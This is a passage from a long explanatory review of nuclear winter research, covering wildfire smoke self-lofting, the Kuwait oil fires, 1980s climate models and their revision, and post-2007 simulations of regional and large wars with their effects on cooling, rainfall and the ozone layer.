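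Most earlier studies of nuclear winter ignored the organic part of the smoke because they assumed it would vanish quickly, whereas in 2017 it lasted for months. However, Toon also said that the cooling after a nuclear war might be somewhat shorter than models had predicted. Soot does not break down in these reactions, so the shorter lifetime may matter less for smoke that contains more soot.

Australia's fires provided a larger test around New Year 2020, when more than 40 fire-driven thunderstorms put smoke into the stratosphere. One large plume climbed from about 15 km to over 31 km in less than two months, according to Science News' *Smoke from Australian fires rose higher into the ozone layer* (2020). Winds of about 15 metres per second circled the plume, and *Australian smoke-charged vortex observations above New Zealand* describes how this rotation kept the smoke together as it rose.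 The Canadian smoke had spread out sooner. A compact plume stays dark and keeps heating itself, so how high it rises depends on its shape as well as its soot content.

Ohneiser and colleagues reproduced the Australian smoke's ascent with 2.5% soot, after raising the optical depths from one satellite instrument by half to correct a likely underestimate. When they used another instrument's figures, the simulated smoke rose slightly too fast even with 1.5% soot, and the match improved when they started it 1 km lower. Starting it 1 km higher could add 5 km to its ascent. The theory explains past plumes well, but it can't yet be used to predict reliably where a new one will be a month later.

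Recent research has focused on these inputs. KIT's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights* describes studies from 2025 and 2026 that simulated how the Australian storms carried smoke as high as 16 km, a height earlier models had consistently underestimated. *Self-lofting and radiative forcing of stratospheric aerosol from major wildfires* (Lebrun, Derimian and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly the Canadian and Australian smoke absorbed light and then how much it changed the Earth's energy balance, for comparison with moderate volcanic eruptions.

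Both plumes began their observed climb in or near the stratosphere, after thunderstorms had lifted them there. The observations confirm that soot can lift smoke from about 12 km to 20 or 30 km, but they do not test the part of the 1985 simulation in which smoke started at 2 to 5 km, or the collapse of the tropopause.

Researchers also expect city smoke to contain a larger share of soot than wildfire smoke, which should make it rise faster, and Yu and colleagues cite predictions that it would reach 50 km or more. Nobody has observed smoke from a burning city rising in this way, though. The Canadian plume contained only about 0.006 Tg of soot, roughly an eighth of a typical estimate for the fires from one nuclear weapon. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* also points out that a nuclear explosion can ignite tens or hundreds of square kilometres at once, whereas a wildfire spreads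 from one or a few points. Whether such fires would send their smoke into the stratosphere is a separate dispute about the source term.

### Why the Kuwait smoke stayed low

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. On 22 January, when the first wells were burning, Sagan predicted on the television programme *Nightline* that the effects would resemble those of the 1815 Tambora eruption. Eight days later, Sagan and Turco gave their reasons in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). They wrote that soot would heat the air and lift itself, and that the smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. Even if it covered only South Asia, it could bring drought and frost, and a single freezing night can destroy a rice crop. They said they could not be certain, but they thought the threat to the food supply of hundreds of millions of people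 was likely enough that it should affect war plans.

They did not forecast a nuclear winter or expect the smoke to rise high enough to damage the ozone layer. Discover (1992) reported that Turco had calculated that a significant amount of smoke would reach the upper troposphere, a thin layer would cover the whole hemisphere, and the Middle East would cool by up to 5 degrees. According to Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, John Birks, who had helped to start the field in 1982, expected significant effects on climate only if 300 to 500 wells burned. The fires would then consume 2 million barrels a day and produce a million tonnes of soot in a month. Birks expected temperatures below freezing where the smoke lingered for several days.

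Other forecasts were much milder. Richard Small, at the research company Pacific-Sierra, assumed less smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 km. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported that the British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little effect on global temperatures. Michael MacCracken, who led the Livermore group, compared the worst plausible cloud to a bad day of pollution at Los Angeles airport. British and German simulations showed local cooling but no change to the Asian monsoon.

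The fires were larger than Birks's condition required. Iraqi forces ignited 610 wells, tanks and refineries, and the fires were burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day when Hobbs and Radke flew through the smoke in May and June 1991. But Hobbs and Radke never found smoke above about 6 km, even after it had travelled 1,600 km over two days, and the stratosphere in the region begins at about 13 km. The Gulf became dark and cool, but the monsoon arrived and the effects on global climate were probably insignificant.

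The largest error was in the amount of soot. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes a day. Birks's figure of a million tonnes a month is about 33,000 tonnes a day, from less than half as much oil as the real fires burned. Per barrel, the fires produced about a twentieth as much soot as Birks had assumed, partly because the oil burned quite efficiently.

The smoke was also paler than expected. Salt water came out of the wells with the oil, and salt made up about 30% of the particles in the combined plume, compared with 15 to 20% for soot. Some individual plumes were white. Even so, near noon the sun heated the smoke at about 25 °C per day, and Hobbs and Radke observed some self-lofting. Stable layers of air near the ground were common in the region, and the fires weren't intense enough to push smoke through them. The particles also attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed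 them within days.

Satellite pictures from March 1991 showed smoke plumes below 3 km near the fires and at 6 to 7 km some 2,000 km downwind, about a day later. Ohneiser and colleagues simulated smoke with 15% soot, found that it rose by 3 to 5.5 km in two days, and concluded that this fits the pictures very well. The match seems weaker than that, since the real smoke rose by 3 to 4 km in about one day. Ordinary updraughts, rather than sunlight, may have caused part of the rise.

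The public predictions about Kuwait therefore failed on magnitude. Small and MacCracken accepted the same physics of soot and sunlight as Sagan and Turco, but got closer because they expected less soot or a lower plume. The later explanations for the error were based on aircraft measurements of the salt, the soot and the smoke's height. These measurements also required a change to the nuclear winter estimates. The latest of those calculations assumed that 3 to 10% of burning petroleum would become soot, with an average of 6%. Hobbs and Radke found less than 1% for the combined plumes from the wells, and 1.6% and 2.8% for two pools of burning oil, which they thought a better model for oil fires in a war. If petroleum supplied 34% of a war's soot, as those calculations assumed, using the average for the two pools would lower the total by about a fifth.

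### Did Siberian smoke climb from the lower atmosphere?

Large fires burned in central Siberia in July and August 2019, with few of the thunderstorms that had carried smoke upward in Canada. Soon afterwards, instruments detected a layer of particles around the tropopause over the Arctic that lasted until May 2020. Ohneiser and colleagues argue that most of it was smoke that had lifted itself there from heights of 2 to 6 km. Conditions favoured self-lifting, with long summer days, weak winds and an optical depth above 2.5 over an area of about 500 by 1,000 km. The layer also appeared just below the tropopause, where their simulations predict that rising smoke should collect.

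Boone and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the particles in the Arctic stratosphere were sulphate from volcanic gas, not smoke. Their satellite measurements of infrared absorption showed only sulphate, and the Raikoke volcano in the Kuril Islands had erupted in June 2019.

Ohneiser's group replied with measurements by lidar, an instrument that sends out laser pulses and analyses the light that particles send back. The layer affected green and ultraviolet light in a proportion that the group regards as a distinctive sign of old smoke. The particles were also round. Smoke becomes round when it spends days in the lower atmosphere and picks up a coating, but it keeps its irregular shape for months if a thunderstorm carries it up within an hour. Volcanic droplets are round too, so the shape is useful evidence only if the light measurements have already established that the particles were smoke.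 The group also found extra carbon monoxide, a gas that fires produce, near the tropopause in August 2019, which is evidence that air from the fires reached that height but doesn't show that sunlight lifted it.

It is difficult to observe smoke lifting itself because turbulence mixes smoke in the troposphere and a satellite sees any one patch only occasionally. The group found one promising case in August 2021, when a satellite passed over the same smoky air above Siberia twice in 15 hours. The smoke appeared to have risen about 2.5 km, about as far as in a simulation with 3.5% soot and an optical depth of 3. However, a single pair of images cannot rule out that other updraughts raised the smoke, and the group concluded that fire-driven thunderstorms had also lifted smoke that summer.

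The answer matters because smoke that can climb from a few kilometres up can reach the stratosphere without a violent fire, as long as it is thick and dark enough and stays clear of rain for several days. Malone's simulated smoke started at about the same height as the Siberian smoke, so the Siberian case bears more directly on the 1985 prediction than the Canadian and Australian plumes do. Ohneiser and colleagues favour self-lofting but still call the cause of the 2019 layer an open question.

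## What did the "nuclear autumn" studies revise?

TTAPS had calculated the cooling in a single column of air, and Sagan had asked for an accurate three-dimensional calculation. Between 1983 and 1986, groups in Moscow, Boulder, Livermore and Los Alamos made several. Thick smoke cooled the land in all of them, though usually by less than in the TTAPS model, and by much less if the war came in winter. Estimates of how much smoke a war would produce also fell in those years. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988) tracked both changes for the US Air Force in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*.

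### What the three-dimensional models added

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, produced the first results in 1983. Their model represented oceans and winds only crudely because Aleksandrov's computer had less memory than an IBM personal computer. They assumed about as much smoke as TTAPS, or more, and the model's continental interiors cooled by 20 to 40 °C. Muench and colleagues give 30 to 40 °C for TTAPS on the same basis. The winds that bring rain to the tropics also changed in the Soviet model. Turco criticised its coarse grid and treatment of radiation, but said the calculations deserved recognition as the first of their kind. Aleksandrov never improved on them, and disappeared during a scientific meeting in Spain in March 1985.

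Covey, Schneider and Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, published a more detailed simulation in March 1984. They put the smoke in an even belt around the world between 30 and 60° N and held it there. Its optical depth from absorption was 3. With TTAPS's absorption figure of 2 square metres per gram, that takes 1.5 grams of smoke above each square metre. For the whole belt this comes to

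1.5 g/m² × 9.3 × 10¹³ m² ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ g = 140 Tg

The oceans softened the cooling far inland, because warm sea air flowed over the continents above the surface and turbulence mixed it down to the ground. In July, western Europe and the western United States cooled much less than the continental interiors. Even so, most of North America and Asia north of 30° N fell below freezing within ten days.

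The season mattered even more. The same belt of smoke cooled the land by 25 °C in July but by only 4 °C in January, when there is little sunlight to block. The TTAPS model, which had no seasons, could not show this difference.

In 1985 Thompson simulated smoke that moved with the winds. He released it over the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, and within ten days it covered almost everything north of 10° N, though its concentration varied at least tenfold from place to place. Despite this patchiness, 180 Tg of smoke cooled the land by 23 °C in July, probably because many of the thinner patches still blocked most of the sunlight.

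Thompson's model had no rain to remove the smoke. The Los Alamos model did, and in July its rain washed out 40% of the smoke in the first six days. Muench and colleagues estimated that this reduced the cooling by 20 to 25%, which roughly fits the runs with 60 and 170 Tg of smoke. But with 500 Tg, the Los Alamos model produced more cooling than Thompson's, so rain was not the only difference between them.

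Rain might remove more smoke than either model allowed. At the British Meteorological Office, Golding and colleagues simulated one region on a grid with points 15 km apart. In their simulation, smoke heated by the sun rose and within twelve hours formed a cloud with enough water to produce rain. A global model with points 500 km apart cannot represent such a cloud. But Golding's model did not include the cloud's effect on the smoke, so it could not show how much smoke the rain would remove.

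A team from Livermore, Oregon State University and Stony Brook kept the smoke fixed in place and varied its properties. When they gave the smoke the same simplified physics as Covey's, their model cooled the land by about 7 °C more than the NCAR model had. They attributed most of the difference to the NCAR model's much stronger mixing of warm air down to the ground. The choice of model therefore mattered almost as much as tripling the smoke from 60 to 180 Tg.

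| Model | Smoke | Season | Average land cooling, 30–60° N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov | As much as TTAPS or more | Yearly average | 20–40 °C (mid-continent only) |
| Covey and colleagues | About 140 Tg, fixed | July | 25 °C |
| | | April | 18 °C |
| | | January | 4 °C |
| Thompson | 60 Tg | July | 14 °C |
| | 180 Tg | July | 23 °C |
| | 540 Tg | July | 26 °C |
| Los Alamos | 60 Tg | July | 10 °C |
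| | 170 Tg | July | 20 °C |
| | 500 Tg | July | 30 °C |
| Livermore and Oregon State | Absorption optical depth 0.9, fixed | July | 11 °C |
| | Absorption optical depth 1.5, fixed | July | 17 °C |

These figures are averages that include coasts, so they are not directly comparable with the drop of 30 to 35 °C in the TTAPS baseline, which described the interior of a planet without oceans. TTAPS's own correction for oceans had already reduced a drop of 35 °C to about 25 °C inland. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, the Livermore laboratory's account of its own research, reports that temperature changes in the centres of continents were similar to those of TTAPS. For a summer war with the same smoke, the first three-dimensional models therefore made a fairly modest correction. The Livermore account also calls the agreement "somewhat deceptive", partly because the new studies had kept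 TTAPS's assumptions about smoke.

### The reappraisal of 1986

These models still left out several effects. A thick layer of soot traps some infrared, which warms the ground. In a one-dimensional model at NCAR, Ramaswamy and Kiehl found that including this effect reduced the cooling by about 7 °C, while adding dust increased it by about 8 °C. Smoke particles also collide and stick together, and larger particles block less light per gram. In the same study, the same mass of smoke let through 2% of normal sunlight when its particles were 0.05 micrometres in radius and 17% when they were 0.5 micrometres.

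Thompson and Schneider published *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan's policy article had appeared. They reported results from a new version of the NCAR model that included rain, clumping, scattering, infrared and dust. For a given amount of smoke, the land cooled much less than in previous studies, and the infrared effect alone made the surface about 6 °C warmer. They concluded that the apocalyptic global outcomes of the original hypothesis, including human extinction, were now vanishingly unlikely.

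The journal's next issue carried three letters about the article. George Rathjens and Ronald Siegel, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the work the most impressive modelling they had seen. They suggested that even "nuclear fall", the American form of "nuclear autumn", might be too strong a term, since 60 Tg of smoke could be the most reasonable estimate. They thought the other effects of a nuclear war were far greater than the climatic ones, and that discussing the climate could even be a diversion.

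Thompson and Schneider did not accept this summary of their work. Rathjens and Siegel had treated a cooling of 3.5 °C between 10 and 30° N as minor, but Thompson and Schneider replied that the model was uncertain and that a disrupted monsoon could cause mass starvation. They would not argue over the term "nuclear fall" and were willing to keep "nuclear winter" as a broad term for effects including reduced sunlight, fallout and severe air pollution. Turco, in another of the letters, did not dispute the new results but pointed out that a summer cooling of only 5 to 10 °C would cause severe problems for agriculture.

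Sagan objected that Thompson and Schneider's graph was misleading because it showed the TTAPS temperatures without the ocean correction. The objection was fair, but Sagan had also left that correction out of most of his own *Foreign Affairs* article. Thompson and Schneider replied that the difference would still be large with the correction. Sagan also questioned how low the smoke started in their model and how quickly it disappeared. These objections are stronger, because smoke that starts higher lasts longer.

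Sagan also disagreed with Thompson and Schneider about policy. He still wanted to cut arsenals below the level at which a nuclear winter was conceivable. Thompson and Schneider rejected the idea of a threshold between minor and major effects, because the cooling would vary so much from place to place and nobody could know the targets in advance.

### How much smoke?

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, published an assessment in 1985. Its baseline was a war of 6,500 megatons that produced 180 Tg of smoke, but Levi and Rothman report that it considered anything from 20 to 650 Tg. In the climate chapter, *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the committee wrote that 180 Tg spread evenly between 30 and 70° N would block nearly all the sunlight, so halving the amount would hardly change the first weeks. At the low end of this range, below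 about 40 to 50 Tg, each further reduction would make the cooling much milder. The committee also wrote that no existing global model simulated all the ways smoke, sunlight, winds and rain affect one another.

The Livermore scientists gave similar thresholds. They expected less than about 50 Tg of smoke to cause mostly regional cooling, and more than about 300 Tg to bring darkness and cold to much of both hemispheres. Between those amounts, the result depended on the height of the smoke, the season and many other factors.

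By early 1986 the estimates were falling. At a Defense Nuclear Agency conference that February, some researchers presented estimates of the fuel in cities that were as low as a third of earlier ones. Others calculated that clumping could cut the smoke's optical depth by up to a factor of three, whereas the National Research Council had expected less than a factor of two. If both reductions were threefold and the first applied to all the fuel, 180 Tg of smoke would darken the sky only as much as 20 Tg had in the earlier calculations.

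In *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (*Nature*, November 1986), Joyce Penner of Livermore reviewed the published figures and concluded that they were consistent with either fairly minor or massive effects on climate. Better climate models could not settle which was right. For Air Force planning in 1988, Muench and colleagues used a low case of 30 Tg and a high case of 110 Tg. They thought many investigators would find the high case larger than a best guess, though it was about half the TTAPS baseline.

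The largest assessment gave more attention to food. SCOPE, an environmental committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, drew on some 350 scientists for a two-volume study, which began with *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*. According to the second volume, on ecology and agriculture, perhaps a billion people could starve if a couple of summer months were only 2 to 4 °C colder than usual, with less sunlight and rain and broken transport. Crops can fail long before the ground freezes, so the revised temperatures are less reassuring than the word "autumn" suggests.

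### Objections to the numbers

Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in August 1984. He doubted that so much smoke would survive the two weeks it needed to spread, and noted that estimates of soot from burning petroleum were very uncertain. He called the idea of a severe change in climate "dubious rather than robust", but wrote that it had not been excluded. Later work on smoke supports much of this. Teller was less accurate about the models. He wrote that Covey's group had found between a half and a tenth of the TTAPS cooling, depending on the season. That fits the group's April and January results, but its July cooling of 25 °C was about 70% of the largest TTAPS drop and close to TTAPS's own estimate that accounted for oceans.

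Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Virginia, went further and questioned whether the ground would cool at all. He argued that gases from the fires would trap heat and that smouldering ruins would add more. Covey's group calculated that the fires would add about 1 watt per square metre, averaged over northern land, while the smoke would remove 200 to 300. Singer was right that infrared mattered, as the 1986 model showed, but it reduced the cooling and did not prevent it.

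Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in *Nature* in January 1986 that the field had failed to quantify its large uncertainties and relied on very approximate global models. He praised Golding's fine-grid simulation as a step towards real science. Schneider, Thompson and Covey replied that the fine-grid modellers still had much work to do on how smoke interacts with cloud water, and that all of this research was a logical progression. Their own 1986 model supports this reply, since it added most of what critics had found missing and gave a milder result.

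### Objections to the publicity

Emanuel also objected that results had appeared in popular magazines before peer review and wrote that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". Rathjens called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" he could remember. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a critical blog post, quotes both remarks.

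Others complained that they could not check the work. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, noted in March 1984 that TTAPS had still not published the promised detailed account of its assumptions. Russell Seitz, who attacked the theory in *The National Interest* and elsewhere in 1986, emphasized the same gap, since the *Science* paper referred readers to a longer work "in preparation". TTAPS had circulated a draft to other researchers in the spring of 1983, which helped specialists but not the wider public. Levi and Rothman still reconstructed the smoke estimate, which is how they found the altered inputs behind the 100-megaton attack.

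The charge of bad faith looks weak. Muench's group visited four research centres in March 1984 and reported general agreement that the researchers had been "very responsible in making their calculations", choosing middle values where data were scarce. The group thought that by 1986 Emanuel's criticism of the publicity was about two years late. The complaint about how the results were presented to the public is much stronger. Sagan's magazine article came out before the paper, and the biologists who warned of extinction seem to have used colder and darker conditions than the published TTAPS baseline, probably from an earlier calculation. This gave people outside the field an exaggerated idea of how certain the worst outcome was, though it doesn't affect whether smoke cools the ground.

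In their 1991 review, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil found that hawks cited the nuclear winter findings in favour of new weapons and missile defence, while doves cited them in favour of arms control or disarmament. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that it had little confidence that anyone could soon predict the size of the effect. As Scouras and colleagues recount, it also argued that possible climate effects only strengthened the existing policy of preventing nuclear war through deterrence. Brian Martin observed in *Nuclear winter: science and politics* (1988) that most of the scientists involved tried to keep science separate from politics, even as others used their results to promote positions on nuclear policy.

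### The TTAPS revision of 1990

By the end of the decade the two sides were often talking about different claims. In May 1989 the newspaper *The Scientist* reported in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* that the theory was making a comeback in a milder version. Thomas Malone (not the Malone of the Los Alamos simulations) wrote in to say that the SCOPE study had resolved the scientific issue in 1985. He quoted its conclusion that the climatic effects "could be potentially more consequential globally than the direct effects". A reply in *The Scientist* called the issue "far from settled", because the temperature drop depended on the amount of smoke, which was still highly uncertain. Malone was right about the mechanism, but the reply was also right that the size of the effect remained uncertain.

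*Climate and Smoke*, the TTAPS team's reassessment, appeared in *Science* in January 1990. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990) wrote that international assessments and many separate studies had reaffirmed the basic physics of nuclear winter, but they expected less cooling than they had in 1983. Browne's *New York Times* report, *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990), focused on the smaller cooling. In the Boulder and Los Alamos model runs of the mid-1980s, 60 to 180 Tg of smoke had cooled northern land by an average of 10 to 23 °C in July, before accounting for trapped infrared.

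Not every revision made the outlook milder: the expected lifetime of smoke after a summer war rose from weeks to months.

| Quantity | In 1983 | By 1990 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke from a large war | About 225 Tg | 30–110 Tg in the Air Force review | Fell |
| Cooling of northern land in July | 30–35 °C inland, or about 25 °C with oceans | 10–23 °C on average | Fell |
| Cooling of northern land in January | No separate figure | About 4 °C | Fell |
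| Lifetime of smoke after a summer war | Weeks | Months | Rose |
| Light absorbed per gram of smoke | 2 m² | 1.2–3 m², depending on age | Stayed similar |
| Soot high in the air cools the ground | Accepted | Accepted | Stayed |

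## Why did models after 2007 find serious cooling from smaller wars?

Hardly anyone worked on nuclear winter between about 1994 and 2006. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the mixing of science with politics, uncertainties that were hard to reduce, and impractical remedies. Sagan, for example, had proposed cutting the superpowers' arsenals by at least 90%. The milder results of 1986 also contributed, because many people in policy circles took "nuclear autumn" to mean that the theory had been disproved.

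As the arsenals of India and Pakistan grew, researchers began to study a possible war between them. By then, climate scientists had built much better models to study global warming, and in 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University led two studies that used one of these models. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated a war between India and Pakistan. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) re-examined the large war studied in the 1980s. Several of the researchers, including Toon, Turco and Stenchikov, had worked on the subject since 1983.

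### Taller models and longer runs

Robock's groups used ModelE, a general circulation model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. It covered much more of the atmosphere than the earlier models and ran for much longer.

| Model | Top of the model | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS (single column) | 38 km | 300 days |
| Covey and colleagues; Thompson | 20 km | 20 days |
| Los Alamos | 32 km | 40 days |
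| ModelE, 2007 | 80 km | 10 years |

Sunlight heats smoke and makes it rise, but in a model the smoke can't rise above the highest layer. In the Boulder model of Covey and Thompson, that layer was only a few kilometres into the stratosphere. In ModelE, the soot rose to near the top of the stratosphere, at about 50 km. Air circulates slowly at that height, so the soot took years to come down. A run of 20 or 40 days would have been too short to show this, even in a taller model.

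The usual measure of how long particles last is the e-folding time, the time in which their mass falls to about 37% of its starting value. For soot from the India–Pakistan war it was six years in ModelE, compared with one year for the droplets from a typical volcanic eruption. The share left after five years is then

soot: e^(−5/6) ≈ 43%
volcanic droplets: e^(−5/1) ≈ 0.7%

ModelE reproduces the one-year lifetime of volcanic droplets, which is a useful check on its winds. But nobody has observed soot lasting for years in the stratosphere. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian fires, which rose only to 23 km, lasted about 150 days.

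*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the India–Pakistan case in WACCM4, a National Center for Atmospheric Research model that reaches 140 km. Rain removed about 28% of the soot in the first few months, whereas ModelE had lost almost none. The rest rose higher than in ModelE and lasted longer, with an e-folding time of 8.7 years. The soot also slowed its own removal by heating the stratosphere and cooling the surface, which more than halved the speed of the rising tropical air that drives the stratosphere's circulation.

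The height of the model is only part of the explanation. *Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict* (Stenke et al., 2013) used a third model with the same top as ModelE, but the soot in that model had an e-folding time of only 4 to 4.6 years.

The new models also included a deep ocean, which prolongs cooling because it warms back up slowly. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, the top 100 metres of the sea stayed more than 0.5 °C colder than normal for twelve years, and sea ice spread and reflected more sunlight. The Earth's surface was still 0.25 to 0.5 °C colder than normal more than twenty years after the war, even though sunlight had already recovered.

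A deep ocean can also speed up the recovery. When Robock's group replaced ModelE's full ocean with a simple layer of surface water, the cooling after ten years was 0.75 °C instead of 0.5 °C, because currents in the full ocean had carried some of the cold away. The soot's long life therefore explains most of the difference between the 2007 results and those of the 1980s.

### The main runs

In the India–Pakistan scenario, each country explodes 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's most populated urban areas. The 100 bombs have less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenal in 2007. In the larger scenarios, smoke rises over the United States and Russia. The figures below are averages for the whole planet, including the oceans, and the lifetimes are e-folding times.

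| Simulation | Soot or smoke | Model | Largest cooling | Later cooling | Lifetime | Largest fall in rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | ModelE | 1.25 °C | 0.5 °C after 10 years | 6 years | 9–10% |
| Mills and colleagues, India–Pakistan | 5 Tg | WACCM4 | 1.6 °C | 1.1 °C after 10 years | 8.7 years | 9% |
| Robock and colleagues, a third of the world's arsenal | 50 Tg | ModelE | Just under half that of the 150 Tg run | Recovery about as slow as in the 150 Tg run | 5.5 years | About 23% |
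| Robock and colleagues, the whole arsenal | 150 Tg | ModelE | 7–8 °C for several years, with a peak near 9 °C | 4 °C after 10 years | 4.6 years | 45–47% |
| Coupe and colleagues, United States–Russia | 150 Tg | WACCM4 | About 9 °C | 0.5–1 °C for up to 15 years | 3.5 years | 58% |

In ModelE, 150 Tg of smoke caused only about six times as much cooling as 5 Tg of soot. Extra soot matters less once the sky is dark, and the modellers had also made the particles in the small war darker. Each gram absorbed as much light as 6.2 square metres of black surface, because the fires were all in cities, whereas the 150 Tg was a mixture of soot, paler smoke and dust that absorbed only 2 square metres per gram. The total absorbing power in each case was

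5 Tg × 6.2 m²/g = 31 million km²
150 Tg × 2.0 m²/g = 300 million km²

By this measure the large war was only about ten times the size of the small one. India and Pakistan are also closer to the equator, where strong sunlight lifts smoke all year.

For the large war, *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compared a new WACCM4 run with the 2007 ModelE run. In both runs, summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. In the new run, the daily minimum temperature in Iowa rose above freezing only once in two years.

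The similar peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two models used different soot. Coupe and colleagues ran WACCM4 with pure soot, which absorbed more than twice as much light per gram as the soot in ModelE. The extra absorption made little difference to the peak, partly because both clouds were already thick enough to reduce sunlight at the ground to 30–40% of normal in the first six months, and partly because WACCM4 cooled less than ModelE for a given loss of sunlight.

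The new run also simulated soot particles sticking together, which ModelE did not. The particles grew to more than ten times their original radius and fell out of the atmosphere sooner. After ten years, less than 2 Tg of soot remained, compared with 19 Tg in ModelE. This more realistic treatment shortened the nuclear winter but did not make its first years milder.

All of these simulations start with the soot already 9 to 14 km up, so they don't test whether a war could put it there. The modellers used 5 Tg, the top of the 1 to 5 Tg range that Toon and colleagues had estimated for the India–Pakistan war. With 1 Tg, the cooling after one year was about a fifth as large. When Robock's group instead released the 5 Tg between about 1 and 2 km up, rain removed half of it within fifteen days, but the other half still climbed into the stratosphere.

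Studies have used 150 Tg of soot to represent very different wars. In 2007 it represented the use of the world's entire arsenal, about 5,000 megatons. In 2019 it represented 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 440 megatons, all aimed at urban areas. Toon's group had estimated 180 Tg of soot for the second war, and Coupe and colleagues rounded this down to match the earlier run. The climate results are the same for either war, but the two wars are not equally likely.

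### New results and new questions

The longer duration was new. TTAPS had modeled a large war and found about a year of cold. With less smoke than the TTAPS baseline, ModelE still showed temperatures 4 °C below normal after ten years. In 1984, Robock had already found cooling that lasted several years, in a simple model where snow and sea ice prolonged it, but he had assumed that the smoke would soon disappear.

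Peak cooling, by contrast, was broadly in line with the 1980s results for a summer war. In ModelE, temperatures in the first two summers after the 150 Tg war fell by more than 20 °C over large areas of North America and more than 30 °C over much of Eurasia.

Newer models predicted more cooling from small wars, and researchers also judged its severity by a different standard. The Livermore scientists had expected less than about 50 Tg of smoke to cause mostly regional cooling, but ModelE produced worldwide cooling that lasted for years from only 5 Tg. This cooling of 1.25 °C would not have counted as nuclear winter in 1983, when scientists were warning of frozen ground in midsummer. Robock and colleagues compared it with the climate of the past thousand years. It was almost twice as large as the previous century's warming and made the world colder than in the Little Ice Age, the cool period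 before industrialisation. Even for 50 Tg, Robock and colleagues wrote that temperatures in Iowa and Ukraine were "not cold enough to be classified as nuclear 'winter'", but they still called the consequences catastrophic because of the threat to food.

### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

Few modellers had studied amounts of soot between 5 and 50 Tg. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues used a Canadian model to simulate the release of 12 to 24 Tg over the United States and Russia. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in most earlier studies. With 12 Tg, the surface cooled by about 0.4 °C in the first two months, was 0.4 °C *warmer* than normal in the first summer, and was about 0.2 °C cooler than normal in years 6 to 15. With 24 Tg, the cooling in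 those later years was about 0.6 °C, much less than Mills and colleagues had found ten years after a war that released only 5 Tg.

Soot that stayed in the lower atmosphere caused the brief warming. It warmed the air, which sent more infrared radiation down to the ground, and suppressed the vertical mixing that normally carries heat away from the surface. Adding soot reduced this effect because thicker smoke lifts itself better. Doubling the release from 12 to 24 Tg raised the amount that reached the higher stratosphere from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg. This resembles the 1985 finding that larger amounts of smoke slow their own removal.

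The model has some of the weaknesses that the 2007 studies were meant to overcome. It represents the stratosphere coarsely, ends far below the top of ModelE, and does not simulate particles clumping. The simulated war also began in January, when the northern sun is weak. Cheung and colleagues could not tell how much each choice contributed to the quick removal. Until other modellers run the same case, the result is a good reason to doubt that cooling can be interpolated between 5 Tg and 150 Tg.

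*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026), a British study, found stronger effects from a simulated war at the Ukraine–Russia border. The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of about 5 °C in Russia and 4 °C in the United States. Rain and snow decreased by about 40% across croplands in the middle latitudes. The disruption lasted about six years, according to the University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

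### Damage to the ozone layer

Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Researchers in the 1980s mainly expected nitrogen oxides to damage it, because the fireballs of large bombs produce these gases and carry them upward. Small bombs do much less of this, but soot from their fires can also destroy ozone. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, soot warmed the stratosphere by more than 30 °C for five years, which sped up the reactions that break ozone down. The soot also warmed the tropopause, which is normally cold enough to freeze most of the water out of rising air. Up to four times as much water vapour then entered the lower stratosphere, where sunlight split it into fragments that destroy more ozone.

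Ozone losses worldwide were 20–25% from the second to the fifth year. The June ultraviolet index reached 12 to 21 over populous parts of North America and southern Europe, where anything above 11 counts as extreme. *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Bardeen et al., 2021) calculated a peak loss of 75% and a recovery time of 15 years for a war with 150 Tg of soot. The soot blocks much of the ultraviolet light at first, so the worst exposure comes a few years later, when the sky has partly cleared but the ozone has not returned.

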